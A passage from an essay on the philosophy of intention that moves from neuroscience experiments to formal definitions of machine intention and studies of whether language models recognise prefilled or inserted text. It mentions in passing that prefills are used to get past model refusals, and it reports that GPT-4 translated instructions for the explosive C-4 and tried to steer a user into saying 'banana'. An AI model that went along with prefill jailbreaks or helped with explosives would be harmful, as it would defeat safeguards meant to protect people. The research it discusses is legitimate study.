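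Wegner and Wheatley go much further and think that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the act. They compare believing that our conscious thoughts cause our acts to believing that a magician's rabbit came out of an empty hat. The experiments don't show this. A smoke alarm may go off when someone makes toast and stay silent during a fire, but that doesn't mean smoke never sets it off. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele (2018) likewise argues that neither Wegner's findings nor Benjamin Libet's work on the timing of intentions shows that intentions play no part in causing our movements.

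### The clock and the tone

Libet asked people to move a finger whenever they felt like it, and to report where a clock's hand had been when they first became aware of intending to move. According to Wegner and Wheatley's summary, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity, called the readiness potential, began at least 550 milliseconds before the movement. People reported becoming aware of their intention 350 to 400 milliseconds after it began. Many readers concluded that the brain had started the act before the person decided on it.

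Aaron Schurger and his colleagues offered a different explanation in 2012. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and when someone has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, she may move when the drift crosses a threshold. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Each recording ends with a rise, because the rise set off the movement, so the average shows a gradual build-up. On this explanation, the decision may come when the activity crosses the threshold, which is much closer to the time people report, and the start of the build-up does not mark a decision.

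This removes the main reason for thinking that the decision came half a second before the participant knew about it, though it does not prove that the reported times are accurate. Moving a finger for no reason is also an odd example of an intentional act, unlike the case of the man at the pump, who had been told about the poison and had plenty of time to think.

In 2002 Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras used Libet's clock to study how people experience the effects of their acts. Participants pressed a key and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. Compared with when each occurred alone, they judged the key press to be about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval seemed about 60 milliseconds shorter than it was. When a magnetic pulse made the finger twitch instead, the twitch seemed earlier and the tone later, so the interval seemed longer.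 The researchers called the shortening "intentional binding", and psychologists began to use it to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it.

Many experiments have replicated the shortening, but it may have little to do with intention. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* reports that it also occurs when people watch someone else act, and when the delay is unpredictable and longer than a second, which is too long for the comparator's predictions to explain. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites evidence that it occurs whenever people connect a cause with an effect. The reversed effect for twitches fits this account, since someone whose finger jumps because of a machine has little reason to connect the jump with a tone.

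*It's Not My Fault* found that the shortening is weaker when a key press turns out to lose money. People's sense of the timing therefore depends partly on what they learn after acting, so the shortening is unlikely to be simply a record of a feeling they had when they acted. It probably shows that people take one event to have caused another, and their own acts are among the causes they know best.

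### Telling a computer to move a ghost

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, compared this measure with people's own judgements. In their first experiment, pressing a key produced a beep, then a computer's spoken command ("up", "down", "left" or "right"), and then the movement of a square on the screen. The 35 participants in the analysis underestimated the interval before the beep, overestimated the one before the square moved, and were about right on the one in between.

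The second experiment was a game. The computer said "left" or "right" as soon as a participant pressed a key, and a ghost then moved that way and won or lost ten points. In one condition, the participant chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, she pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. The researchers analysed the results of 47 people and found binding between the key press and the computer's voice, but none between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no difference.

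But when the researchers asked people how much they had caused the ghost's movement, those who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused it, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they had not. Didion and colleagues conclude that people may judge that they caused an outcome without having an immediate feeling of agency over it.

The figures don't quite establish this. Because people misjudge long and short intervals differently, the researchers compared each estimate's error with the error expected for an interval of that length, based on all the estimates together. If one interval comes out shorter than expected, the other will tend to come out longer. So the results show that the interval before the ghost moved felt longer *relative to* the one before the voice, but they are weaker evidence that there was no binding at all. The researchers do report that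 the uncorrected errors showed a similar pattern in the first experiment. The interval they measured also began with the computer's voice, not with an action by the participant.

Someone who pressed the space bar caused the ghost to move, because it would have stayed still otherwise, but she did not choose which way it went. Most participants seem to have answered a question about control when the researchers asked them about causing. On Davidson's criterion, a person who pressed the space bar to make the ghost move was the agent of its movement. If it went left, she moved it left, though not intentionally under that description.

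### "What did I say?"

The feeling of acting can therefore occur without an act, and people can make movements without feeling that they are making them. Most of these experiments do not refute Anscombe's view that agents know what they are intentionally doing without observing it, because they are not about this practical knowledge, which is not a feeling.

The parietal patient who thought he had talked had to ask what he had said. People who say something on purpose usually know what they are saying, even if they don't know how it sounded or whether anyone heard. The current gave him the impression of having spoken, but not of having said anything in particular. If the surgeon had asked why he said it, he could not have given a reason, and he probably could not even have answered "No particular reason." So he had a feeling of acting without even the appearance of practical knowledge.

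The premotor patients did not know that their arms were moving, but they weren't moving them intentionally, and Anscombe doesn't claim that people know about every movement of their bodies. Similarly, someone holding the weight on a chain makes it swing, but not on purpose. She can say that she was not aware of making it swing, which is one of Anscombe's ways of rejecting the question "Why?"

The students who answered for somebody else are a harder case. They knew that they were pressing keys, and why. But they were right 87 per cent of the time, which could hardly be chance, so they also seem to have been answering the questions without fully realising it. Anscombe could say that they answered unintentionally while intentionally trying to follow someone's fingers. This seems right, although it is strange that anyone can answer a whole series of questions correctly without intending to.

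Crick, Koch and colleagues (2004), in *Consciousness and Neurosurgery*, describe a patient who would set off for work by bicycle and sometimes find himself riding home, apparently having turned round during a seizure. Steering a bicycle requires constant correction, so on Frankfurt's account something was guiding it, whether or not it was the man. But he can't tell us whether he knew what he was doing, because such seizures also affect memory. He may have known that he was turning round and then forgotten it.

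The patients whose hands stopped are a more serious problem for Anscombe. They were moving a hand on purpose and could have said why. When the current stopped the hand, they still intended to move it and did not notice that it had stopped. Anscombe could reply that the mistake was in the performance, as with the man who presses the wrong button, and that such mistakes are rare. But the patients still did not know what their hands were doing, so intending to move a hand is not enough for knowing that one is moving it. It is normally easy to overlook what else is needed, because people notice almost at once when a hand stops doing what they want.

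## The surgical robot whose patient dies: defining intention for machines

The people in these experiments could tell a researcher what they had been trying to do, but a machine may have no answer, or its answer may be poor evidence. Some computer scientists therefore define intention by what an agent would have chosen if things had been different. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) borrows an example from Hal Ashton about a robot that removes brain tumours. One patient will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The robot operates, and the patient dies.

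The operation caused the patient's death, and the robot could foresee that it probably would, but the robot was trying to save him. Ward and colleagues show this by asking what outcome, if guaranteed, would have made it just as good for the robot to leave the patient alone. His survival would have, because the robot would then have had no reason to operate, but his death would not.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

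A structural causal model is a list of variables with equations that fix the value of each from the values of others. In such a model, an equation might make a household poisoned if somebody fills its cistern with contaminated water. Hammond, Fox and colleagues explain in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) that an intervention deliberately changes a variable from outside the system and leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged.

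Ward and colleagues build on a definition of intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Suppose an agent chooses *a* when it could have chosen *b*. It intends the outcomes in a set *Y* if

*expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of b with Y guaranteed*

and no smaller set taken from *Y* would be enough. Utility is a number for how much the agent values a result, and expected utility is its average, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. "Guaranteed" means that the outcomes in *Y* turn out as they would have done under *a*.

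As an invented example, suppose the patient's survival is worth 100 to the robot, operating subtracts 1, and surgery saves him one time in ten. Operating is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, and leaving him alone is worth 0. Guaranteeing that he dies if left alone keeps that option at 0, still worse than operating. But if he were going to survive anyway in the cases where surgery would have saved him, leaving him alone would be worth 10, more than operating. So the robot intends his survival and not his death.

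Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdict about a human surgeon, but in a different way. They first ask which variables an agent wants to affect, and then say it intends the best result it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object to the second step. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it can't make users fall asleep. The older definition implies that the algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues count only the cases in which the agent's choice makes the difference.

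### Two pumpers

We can also apply the definition to the two men at the pump, the one who only wants his pay and the one who wants the party chiefs dead. Suppose the hired man values his wage at 10, loses 2 if the household is poisoned, and loses 1 from the effort of pumping. The conspirator has the same losses, but instead of a wage, he values the fall of the regime at 10, which the poisoning will cause. Either man could idle instead.

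| Choice | Outcome guaranteed | Hired man | Conspirator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | none | 7 | 7 |
| Idle | none | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | his wage | 10 | – |
| Idle | the regime's fall | – | 10 |
| Idle | the poisoning | −2 | 8 |

Pumping gives the hired man 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. If he were going to get his wage anyway, idling would give him 10, so he intends to earn his wage. If only the poisoning were going to happen anyway, idling would give him −2, so he does not intend the poisoning. Guaranteeing both would give him 8 for idling, which also beats pumping, but guaranteeing the wage alone is enough to make idling better. The condition about smaller sets therefore excludes the poisoning from what he intends.

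If the household were going to be poisoned without the conspirator's help, the regime would fall and idling would give him 10 − 2 = 8. He therefore intends the poisoning as a means, although he dislikes it as much as the hired man does. This is close to van Miltenburg's test for the two men, but with numbers, and it agrees with Anscombe.

Suppose a hired man has a grudge, so the poisoning adds 2 to his payoff instead of subtracting 2. Pumping then gives him 11. If his wage were guaranteed, idling would give him only 10, so he would still pump. Idling becomes as good only if both the wage and the poisoning are guaranteed, so by the definition he intends both. Now suppose the pump is stiff, and the effort of working it subtracts 3. Pumping gives him 9, so the guaranteed wage is enough to make him idle, and by the definition he no longer intends the poisoning. It seems odd that a stiff pump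 could clear someone of intending murder when his feelings about the victims are the same. The definition seems to count a result as intended only if it would have been worth the effort by itself once he had his wage, but a person may act partly for the sake of a result that wouldn't have been.

The man who is only there for the money can still be blameworthy, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness without reference to intention. It depends on how much more likely the act made the bad outcome than some alternative would have, with a discount if the alternative was costly. If idling would certainly have spared the household, and we don't count the lost wage as a cost, the hired man's blameworthiness is 1, the maximum.

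### Who draws up the model

Because the probabilities are the agent's own, the definition does not require him to be right or confident. Suppose the conspirator thinks there is only one chance in five that the water is poisoned. Pumping is still worth 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 to him, which is better than idling, so he still intends the poisoning. This fits Davidson's man with the carbon paper, who seems to intend ten copies without expecting them. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice that we would hardly say someone who buys a lottery ticket *intends* to win five million dollars, only that he hopes to.

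The choice of alternatives is harder to defend. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results. If the alternative is a job with the same pay that would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would earn the same money either way.

Listing every alternative doesn't help. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who funds five schools and four clinics, cares about them equally, and could instead have funded two schools and five clinics. If the five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to get the extra clinic, so by their definition he intends only the schools. To avoid this, they compare his choice with doing nothing. That gives the right answer, and they argue that a natural default is often the right comparison, but they accept that people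 may disagree about which alternatives to include. It isn't obvious what doing nothing would be for a language model, which produces some text whenever it is run.

What counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a woman diverts it onto a side track that loops back to the main one. A man is standing on the side track, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death, she intends the trolley to hit him but doesn't intend to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intends to kill him.

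This is the same problem as Bennett's terror bomber, where the victims' being dead and their looking dead could be treated as one variable or two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using one variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. That may be a fair description of how she sees the situation, but it would excuse a terror bomber merely because he could imagine his victims looking dead without being dead. The mathematics clarifies what the disagreement is about but does not settle it.

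### The climber's alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss Davidson's climber. They require an intended act to be one of at least two that were open to the agent, and they argue that the climber had no alternative by the time his nervous hand opened. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model alone. Whoever applies the model must decide whether to list "hold on" among his options, which requires already knowing whether he let go or lost his grip. If the option is listed, the climber passes the test for intention, because he would be better off without the weight and would have held on if he had been going to lose it anyway.

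They have a better answer to one of Roderick Chisholm's cases. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew had no wish to run over a stranger, so he did not intend to hit the pedestrian. But suppose he recognises his uncle in the road, and this makes his hands shake. He now has the right belief and the right preference, so the same problem returns.

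It would be unfair to fault Ward and colleagues much for this, because they say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, not intentional action. They define what a choice was for and assume that there was a choice.

The definition doesn't mention self-knowledge either. The agent needs beliefs about pumps and poison but none about what it is doing. The definition is therefore easy to apply to the woman who works a pump in the dark, since she intends to fill the cistern whether or not she knows that she is filling it. But a machine could also meet the definition without having anything that corresponds to Anscombe's practical knowledge.

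### A coin, a banana and an explosive

Nobody can look up a neural network's probabilities and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition based on behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that makes the best choice however its surroundings change, given a rule for ties. But many simpler things also adapt. A thermostat switches off the heating if sunshine has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent.

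In 2024 Ward and colleagues applied the definition to CoinRun, a video game where a player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right end. With the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for running to the end. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was near, so it did intend to get the coin.

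The verdict on the first program is probably right, but it depends on what the program could recognise. A man who walked past his wages in an envelope on the path might not want them, or he might think the envelope was somebody else's because he was sure that his employer always pays at the far end of the garden.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, and kept trying if he had suggested an apple. Ward and colleagues take these changes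 in behavior as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get help in the first case and to say "banana" in the second.

Each demonstration used a single conversation, and one gave the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused to translate them when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, because it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed.

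Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The first explanation would apply equally to a hired man who had never heard about the poison. If someone told him not to worry about the household because this water had already poisoned them, he would stop pumping in horror. An observer who knew only that he stopped when the poisoning was certain would conclude that he had been trying to poison them. This mistake is particularly hard to avoid with a language model, because the experimenter usually guarantees an outcome by adding a sentence, which may also give the model other information.

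More recent work tries to supplement behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves towards a goal on a grid with the best possible ones, and also analyses the model's internal representations. The model's success varied with the difficulty of the grid but not much with changes that left the difficulty the same. The paper nevertheless acknowledges that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

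### A rabbit at the end of the line

Before looking for an intention inside a model, we need to know what would count as one. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) uses "intention" to mean the whole internal state from which a model produces its words. By that definition, a model could never write anything without an intention, so the word would no longer distinguish what the model meant to write from what it didn't.

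Finding a state that represents an intention is also not enough to show that a machine has that intention. A detective can know that the shopper intends to buy butter without intending to buy any himself. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that language models can likewise represent what the sender of a message is trying to achieve without acting on it.

The philosopher Iwan Williams sets out a more demanding standard in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, a 2026 interview about his work on language models. He looks for five features typical of human intentions. Intentions direct behaviour rather than merely describe the world. They can concern the distant future as well as the next moment, and they can be as vague as wanting a well-paid job. They commit a person to one option among several. They also shape further planning, since someone who intends to go on holiday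 has to buy a ticket.

His first candidate comes from the 2024 paper *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a model reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", it usually continues with "down". Eric Todd and his colleagues found a compact pattern of internal activity that carries the task, which they call a function vector. When they added the pattern for opposites while a model was processing only the word "common", it produced "rare".

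The pattern directs behaviour, and it is fairly abstract, because it stands for naming opposites in general. But it may be less abstract than it looks. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept are almost unrelated when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. Someone who intends to name an opposite can do it in either format with the same intention. (Opiełka and colleagues did find other patterns that were more stable.)

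Williams's second candidate comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025 on its AI model Claude. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern for "rabbit" was active before Claude had written any of the second line, and it influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in other models, some with as few as a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They could change a rhyme by altering a model's activity at the end of the previous line, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

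This looks like planning, since the words in between are means to the rhyme, but it is less clear that the pattern's job is to direct anything. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word in texts people have already written, and when the two differ, the mistake is in the prediction, not the text. Its states therefore have the detective's direction of fit. When the model later writes its own text, the same states determine what appears, as if the shopper were using the detective's predictions as his shopping list. Williams thinks the pattern's job may differ between models, because some kinds of training do have the model generate text.

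He finds commitment the weakest point. People who intend to meet a friend for lunch do not normally also intend to be on a plane at that time. But at the end of the first line, the system has patterns for "habit" and "grab it" active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all of them seem to influence what follows. The system then draws each word at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt might produce a line ending in "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on others.

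But people sometimes aim at incompatible things, as Bratman's ambidextrous player did. Williams, who relies heavily on Bratman's account of commitment, treats the competing rhymes much as Bratman treated the player's two targets. Anyone who agrees with McCann that the player intended to hit the target has less reason to take the other rhymes as evidence that Claude had no intention. It might also be a mistake to look for commitment only in the patterns, because once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", it normally can't change the words, and few endings would both rhyme and make sense.

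## Words inserted into a language model's answer: can a model tell its own output?

Claude normally can't change a word once it has written it, but other people can. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and for each new word it draws on the whole conversation so far, including what it has already written. Developers can therefore write the beginning of an answer and let the model continue from there. This inserted text is called a prefill. People sometimes use prefills to get past a model's refusals, and Anthropic trains Claude to resist them.

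### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to read an ordinary sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and immediately say what word came to mind. He replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

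A model could use either of two methods to tell whether it produced the word "bread". It could reread the sentence and infer that it was unlikely to have produced that word, which anyone with the transcript could also do. Or it could use predictions it made before the word appeared, because a model computes what is likely to come next as it reads a sentence and can draw on those results later.

To find out whether the models used such leftovers, Lindsey used concept injection, which means adding a pattern that stands for a concept to a model's internal activity. He obtained the pattern for bread by recording the activity when a model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activity for a hundred other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activity on the words of the sentence, before the prefilled answer.

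With the pattern in place, the models more often said they had meant the word, and they made up reasons for it. Claude Opus 4.1 gave such a strange explanation for "bread" that it took the claim back. For another word, it gave a plausible explanation and stood by it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. He also ran two controls. In one, he injected the pattern for a different random word, to check that the models weren't just reacting to being tampered with. The drop in apologies depended on the pattern matching the prefilled word. In the other, he injected the right pattern later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant what it said, and this did not have a similar effect.

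Of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, both from 2025, showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. But for each model, he used the largest drop he found across several injection strengths and many injection locations. With only 50 pairs, the largest of many drops will be partly luck, so the small effects may be due to chance.

### The margarine in the basket

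Suppose a stranger slips margarine into the basket of Anscombe's shopper, and at the till the shopper's wife asks whether he meant to buy it. If he hadn't thought about margarine at all, he will say no. If he happened to be thinking about margarine as he walked down the aisle, he may say yes and add that it is for baking. He won't say yes if he had been thinking about jam, or if he starts thinking about margarine only when his wife asks.

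The models' answers depend in the same way on what was happening in them before the word appeared, not only on the text. It is less clear that they rely on a record of what they were going to say. The injection may have made them associate the sentence itself with bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable word to produce. Lindsey checked whether the models could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had stopped them from reading it properly, but a model might copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with the wrong things. Lindsey allows that a model might draw on anything between the raw text and a finished prediction. The injection also worked best only slightly past the middle of the model's layers, the stages in which it processes text, and one might expect a finished prediction to come later.

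Whatever the models rely on, their claim of authorship is false, because Lindsey typed in the word "bread" and it would have been there without the injected pattern. The students in the "I Spy" experiment were in a similar position when they heard "swan" just before somebody else stopped the cursor on a swan.

The model's claim can't express practical knowledge, because nothing in the model caused the word. But when nobody interferes, the state that makes a word likely also helps to produce it, so a model that relied on this state would be right about what it meant, and not by luck. The shopper is usually right about his basket too. Even then, the model seems to find out whether it meant a word by comparing the word with something it has stored. This is closer to Sarah Paul's view, that we infer what we are doing from what we intend, than to Anscombe's.

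In the ordinary apologies, the model attributes the mistake to the word rather than to its own earlier state. In that respect, the earlier state is like the shopper's list rather than the detective's notebook. But the model may just have learned that people apologise when they say something irrelevant.

The question is also flawed because both answers it offers are false. The model neither meant to say "bread" nor said it by accident, because somebody else put the word in its answer. It is in the position of Davidson's coffee drinker when somebody jiggles his hand. A model that apologises for the word accepts it as its own slip. Lindsey's experiment therefore shows when a model will accept that it intended a word, but not whether it can tell that somebody else wrote it.

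### Changing the list afterwards

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked a model about this more directly. They told Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to answer a question and then report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. One question asked the model to think of a food and explain why it found that food interesting.

A model trained as an assistant has usually settled on a topic before it writes its first word. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked each question 50 times, the model's answers kept returning to the same few topics, while the base model, without that training, covered a much wider range. So if the experimenters begin an answer about food with "Haggis is", the model probably had not chosen that topic, and it could often detect the mismatch.

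As a model reads a question, it stores the results of its processing for each word so that it can use them later. Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored results for the open question about food with those for a question that asked specifically about haggis. They left the text unchanged, and they could make the replacement after the model had finished its answer. On the five topics where the model had reliably detected short prefills, the probability that it would report one had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, it was below 0.01 on four topics and 0.16 on the other.

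The reverse worked too. When the model had freely chosen a food and the experimenters inserted the stored results for haggis, it reported that somebody had prefilled its answer. They produced such false reports on all eight topics they tried, but the change did not work at every point where they made it.

Together, the two papers cover four situations:

| Who wrote the words | The model's earlier state | What the model tends to report |
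|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | left alone | It did not mean them, or someone inserted them |
| Experimenter | altered to match them | They are its own |
| Model | left alone | They are its own |
| Model | altered so as not to match | Someone inserted them |

The reports follow the match between the words and the earlier state, and not who wrote the words.

This need not conflict with Lindsey's second control, in which a late injection did not work, because that injection went into the model's processing of the later question. Asvin G. and Lindsey also made their change late, but they changed the record of the earlier question. It is as if somebody took the list out of the shopper's pocket at the till and wrote "margarine" on it. When his wife asks about the margarine, he looks at the list and says he meant to buy it.

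People also rely on memory when asked what they meant a minute ago, and anyone who could rewrite their memories could presumably fool them too. Anscombe was mainly interested in what people know about what they are doing now. The shopper reaching for the butter knows without checking that he means to take it. These experiments concern words already in the answer, so they leave open whether a model has comparable knowledge while it is writing.

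### Reading one's own prose

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a sign of recognition that does not depend on asking the model anything. Before each word, a model gives every possible next word a probability *p*. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is:

*H = −Σ p ln p*

If the model is sure of the next word, *H* is 0. If it gives "tea" and "coffee" a half each, *H* is about 0.69, and if it thinks a hundred words equally likely, *H* is about 4.6. (The unit is the nat.)

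Five models answered the same 20 questions, then each read all the answers. Each was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text across the models they studied. The gap in uncertainty between a model's own answers and those of other models was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

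The fact that a model chooses likely words can't fully explain why its own text is predictable to it. The base version of OLMo-3, another open model, showed no such gap even for text it had written itself. The gap appeared after the first stage of assistant training, at first only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. Later stages extended it to text placed elsewhere.

Part of the mechanism involves surprise, which is −ln *p* for a word to which the model gave probability *p*. A word given one chance in a thousand has a surprise of about 6.9. The models keep an internal record of how surprising the latest word was, and when the experimenters increased the recorded value, the models became more uncertain about what came next. A model finds few surprises in its own answer, so it becomes more confident as it reads. Similarly, a woman may read her own old letters more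 easily than a stranger's without thinking about who wrote them.

The model apparently doesn't use this signal when somebody asks whether its answer contains a prefill. The experimenters split the effect of their change to the stored results into the part involving surprise and entropy and the rest. The first part alone did not alter the model's verdict, while the rest alone altered it as much as the whole change did. So the model responds to its own words in at least two ways, and its reports about prefills don't rely on the one that makes it confident.

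Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the explicit reports only on Llama-3.1-70B, which is well behind the best current models, and they used simple questions. Other models may tell their own output from inserted words differently.

### The thought about the ocean

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. Lindsey sets four conditions for it. A model's report about its own state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and the model must not have inferred it by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as one of its own before reporting it. If somebody stimulates a model until it is bound to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love". The answer is true, but the model did not recognise anything about itself before it said the word.

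To get closer to testing this last condition, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey concedes that he has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

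*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two objections. Singh and colleagues argue that a general ability to detect anomalies could explain the behaviour. Hahami and colleagues found that part of an injection's effect is simply to make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey had tried to rule this out by injecting the same patterns while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models did not say yes more often.

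Zou and colleagues showed three small open models a list of ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. Instead of answering yes or no, the model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". The text was the same in every trial, so the models could not find the answer by reading it. On average, they chose the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten words. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best.

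The researchers then found that two small groups of attention heads in each model were responsible. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. One group affects whether the model reports an injection, and the other affects which word it names. When the researchers reset the first group, the model tended to answer "none" even though the second group still carried information about the location. A model can therefore have information about its own state without reporting it.

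This answers the objection about saying yes but not the one about anomalies. Zou and colleagues, however, deny that detecting an anomaly in one's own processing is an alternative to introspection, and they seem to be right if introspection only means having some access to one's own states. But knowing that something odd has happened inside you is very different from knowing what you were about to say, and only the second has much to do with intention.

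Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, thinks the question about introspection remains unresolved and suggests studying proprioception, which is easier to check. In people, proprioception is the sense of where their limbs are. Some language models process each word with only a few of their many specialised parts, and which parts they used is a matter of fact. Geiping successfully trained models to report facts like this about their own processing. He contrasts proprioception with introspection, which philosophers such as Sydney Shoemaker have denied is a sense, partly because being aware of a mental state may be part of what makes it the state it is.

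The constitutive claim, that an agent's practical knowledge helps make her act what it is, has a similar form. If it is right, no amount of proprioception will become practical knowledge.

### "Me" or "not me"

A model might still be able to work out who wrote its answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models this and let them reply only "me" or "not me". They began with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether one would choose independent or blockbuster games, and for each model kept those it answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the option the model had not chosen.

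Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on whether they were in its reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier reply. It never denied writing text that was its own. With the most helpful prompts, it recognised 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures probably understate what it can do.

Recognising an insertion and refusing to go along with it were largely separate. When the inserted text was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 disowned it but still followed its argument 28 per cent of the time. When the text was a whole earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference without disowning the reply, also 28 per cent of the time. Changes of style mainly affected whether a model disowned the text, while the choice the text favoured mainly affected whether the model kept to its own preference.

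The models were less consistent on longer transcripts. Opus 4.5 was good at telling whether it had done a programming task but close to chance on ordinary chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. Some of the clues were only incidentally related to authorship. The researchers' software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when it explained why a message was not its own. Such an inference relies on evidence, like the detective's knowledge, and so differs from the shopper's knowledge of his own act.

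GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were also more likely to claim a programming task as their own if it had succeeded. This might be reasonable, though it looks like vanity. A good cook who finds a burnt cake in the kitchen has some reason to think somebody else baked it. But she is judging by her general record, and if she had baked this cake, we would expect her to know that without thinking about her record. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, answered "not me" for nearly every programming transcript, including most of its own successes.

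Opus 4.6 may still have been able to distinguish them to some degree, because a model could deny everything but be more hesitant about some denials than others. In a more controlled test, the researchers replaced single replies in fixed conversations and measured how well 14 models ranked the replaced replies as more suspicious than the originals. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. But when Wang and colleagues asked models to continue such conversations, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

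### "Lantern is replaced with lantern"

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tests whether language models mention that a word in their answer was replaced while they were writing it. Whenever a model wrote "the", Cetoli's program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and let the model continue. He tested 19 open models on 100 factual questions with 101 replacements, for 10,100 trials per model.

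Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the replies included a statement that a word had been switched, and the rate was no higher than 1.3 per cent for any model. Comments that a word was out of place were much more common, appearing in 1 to 46 per cent of replies, depending on the model. Most replies became muddled or repetitive. One model, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself.

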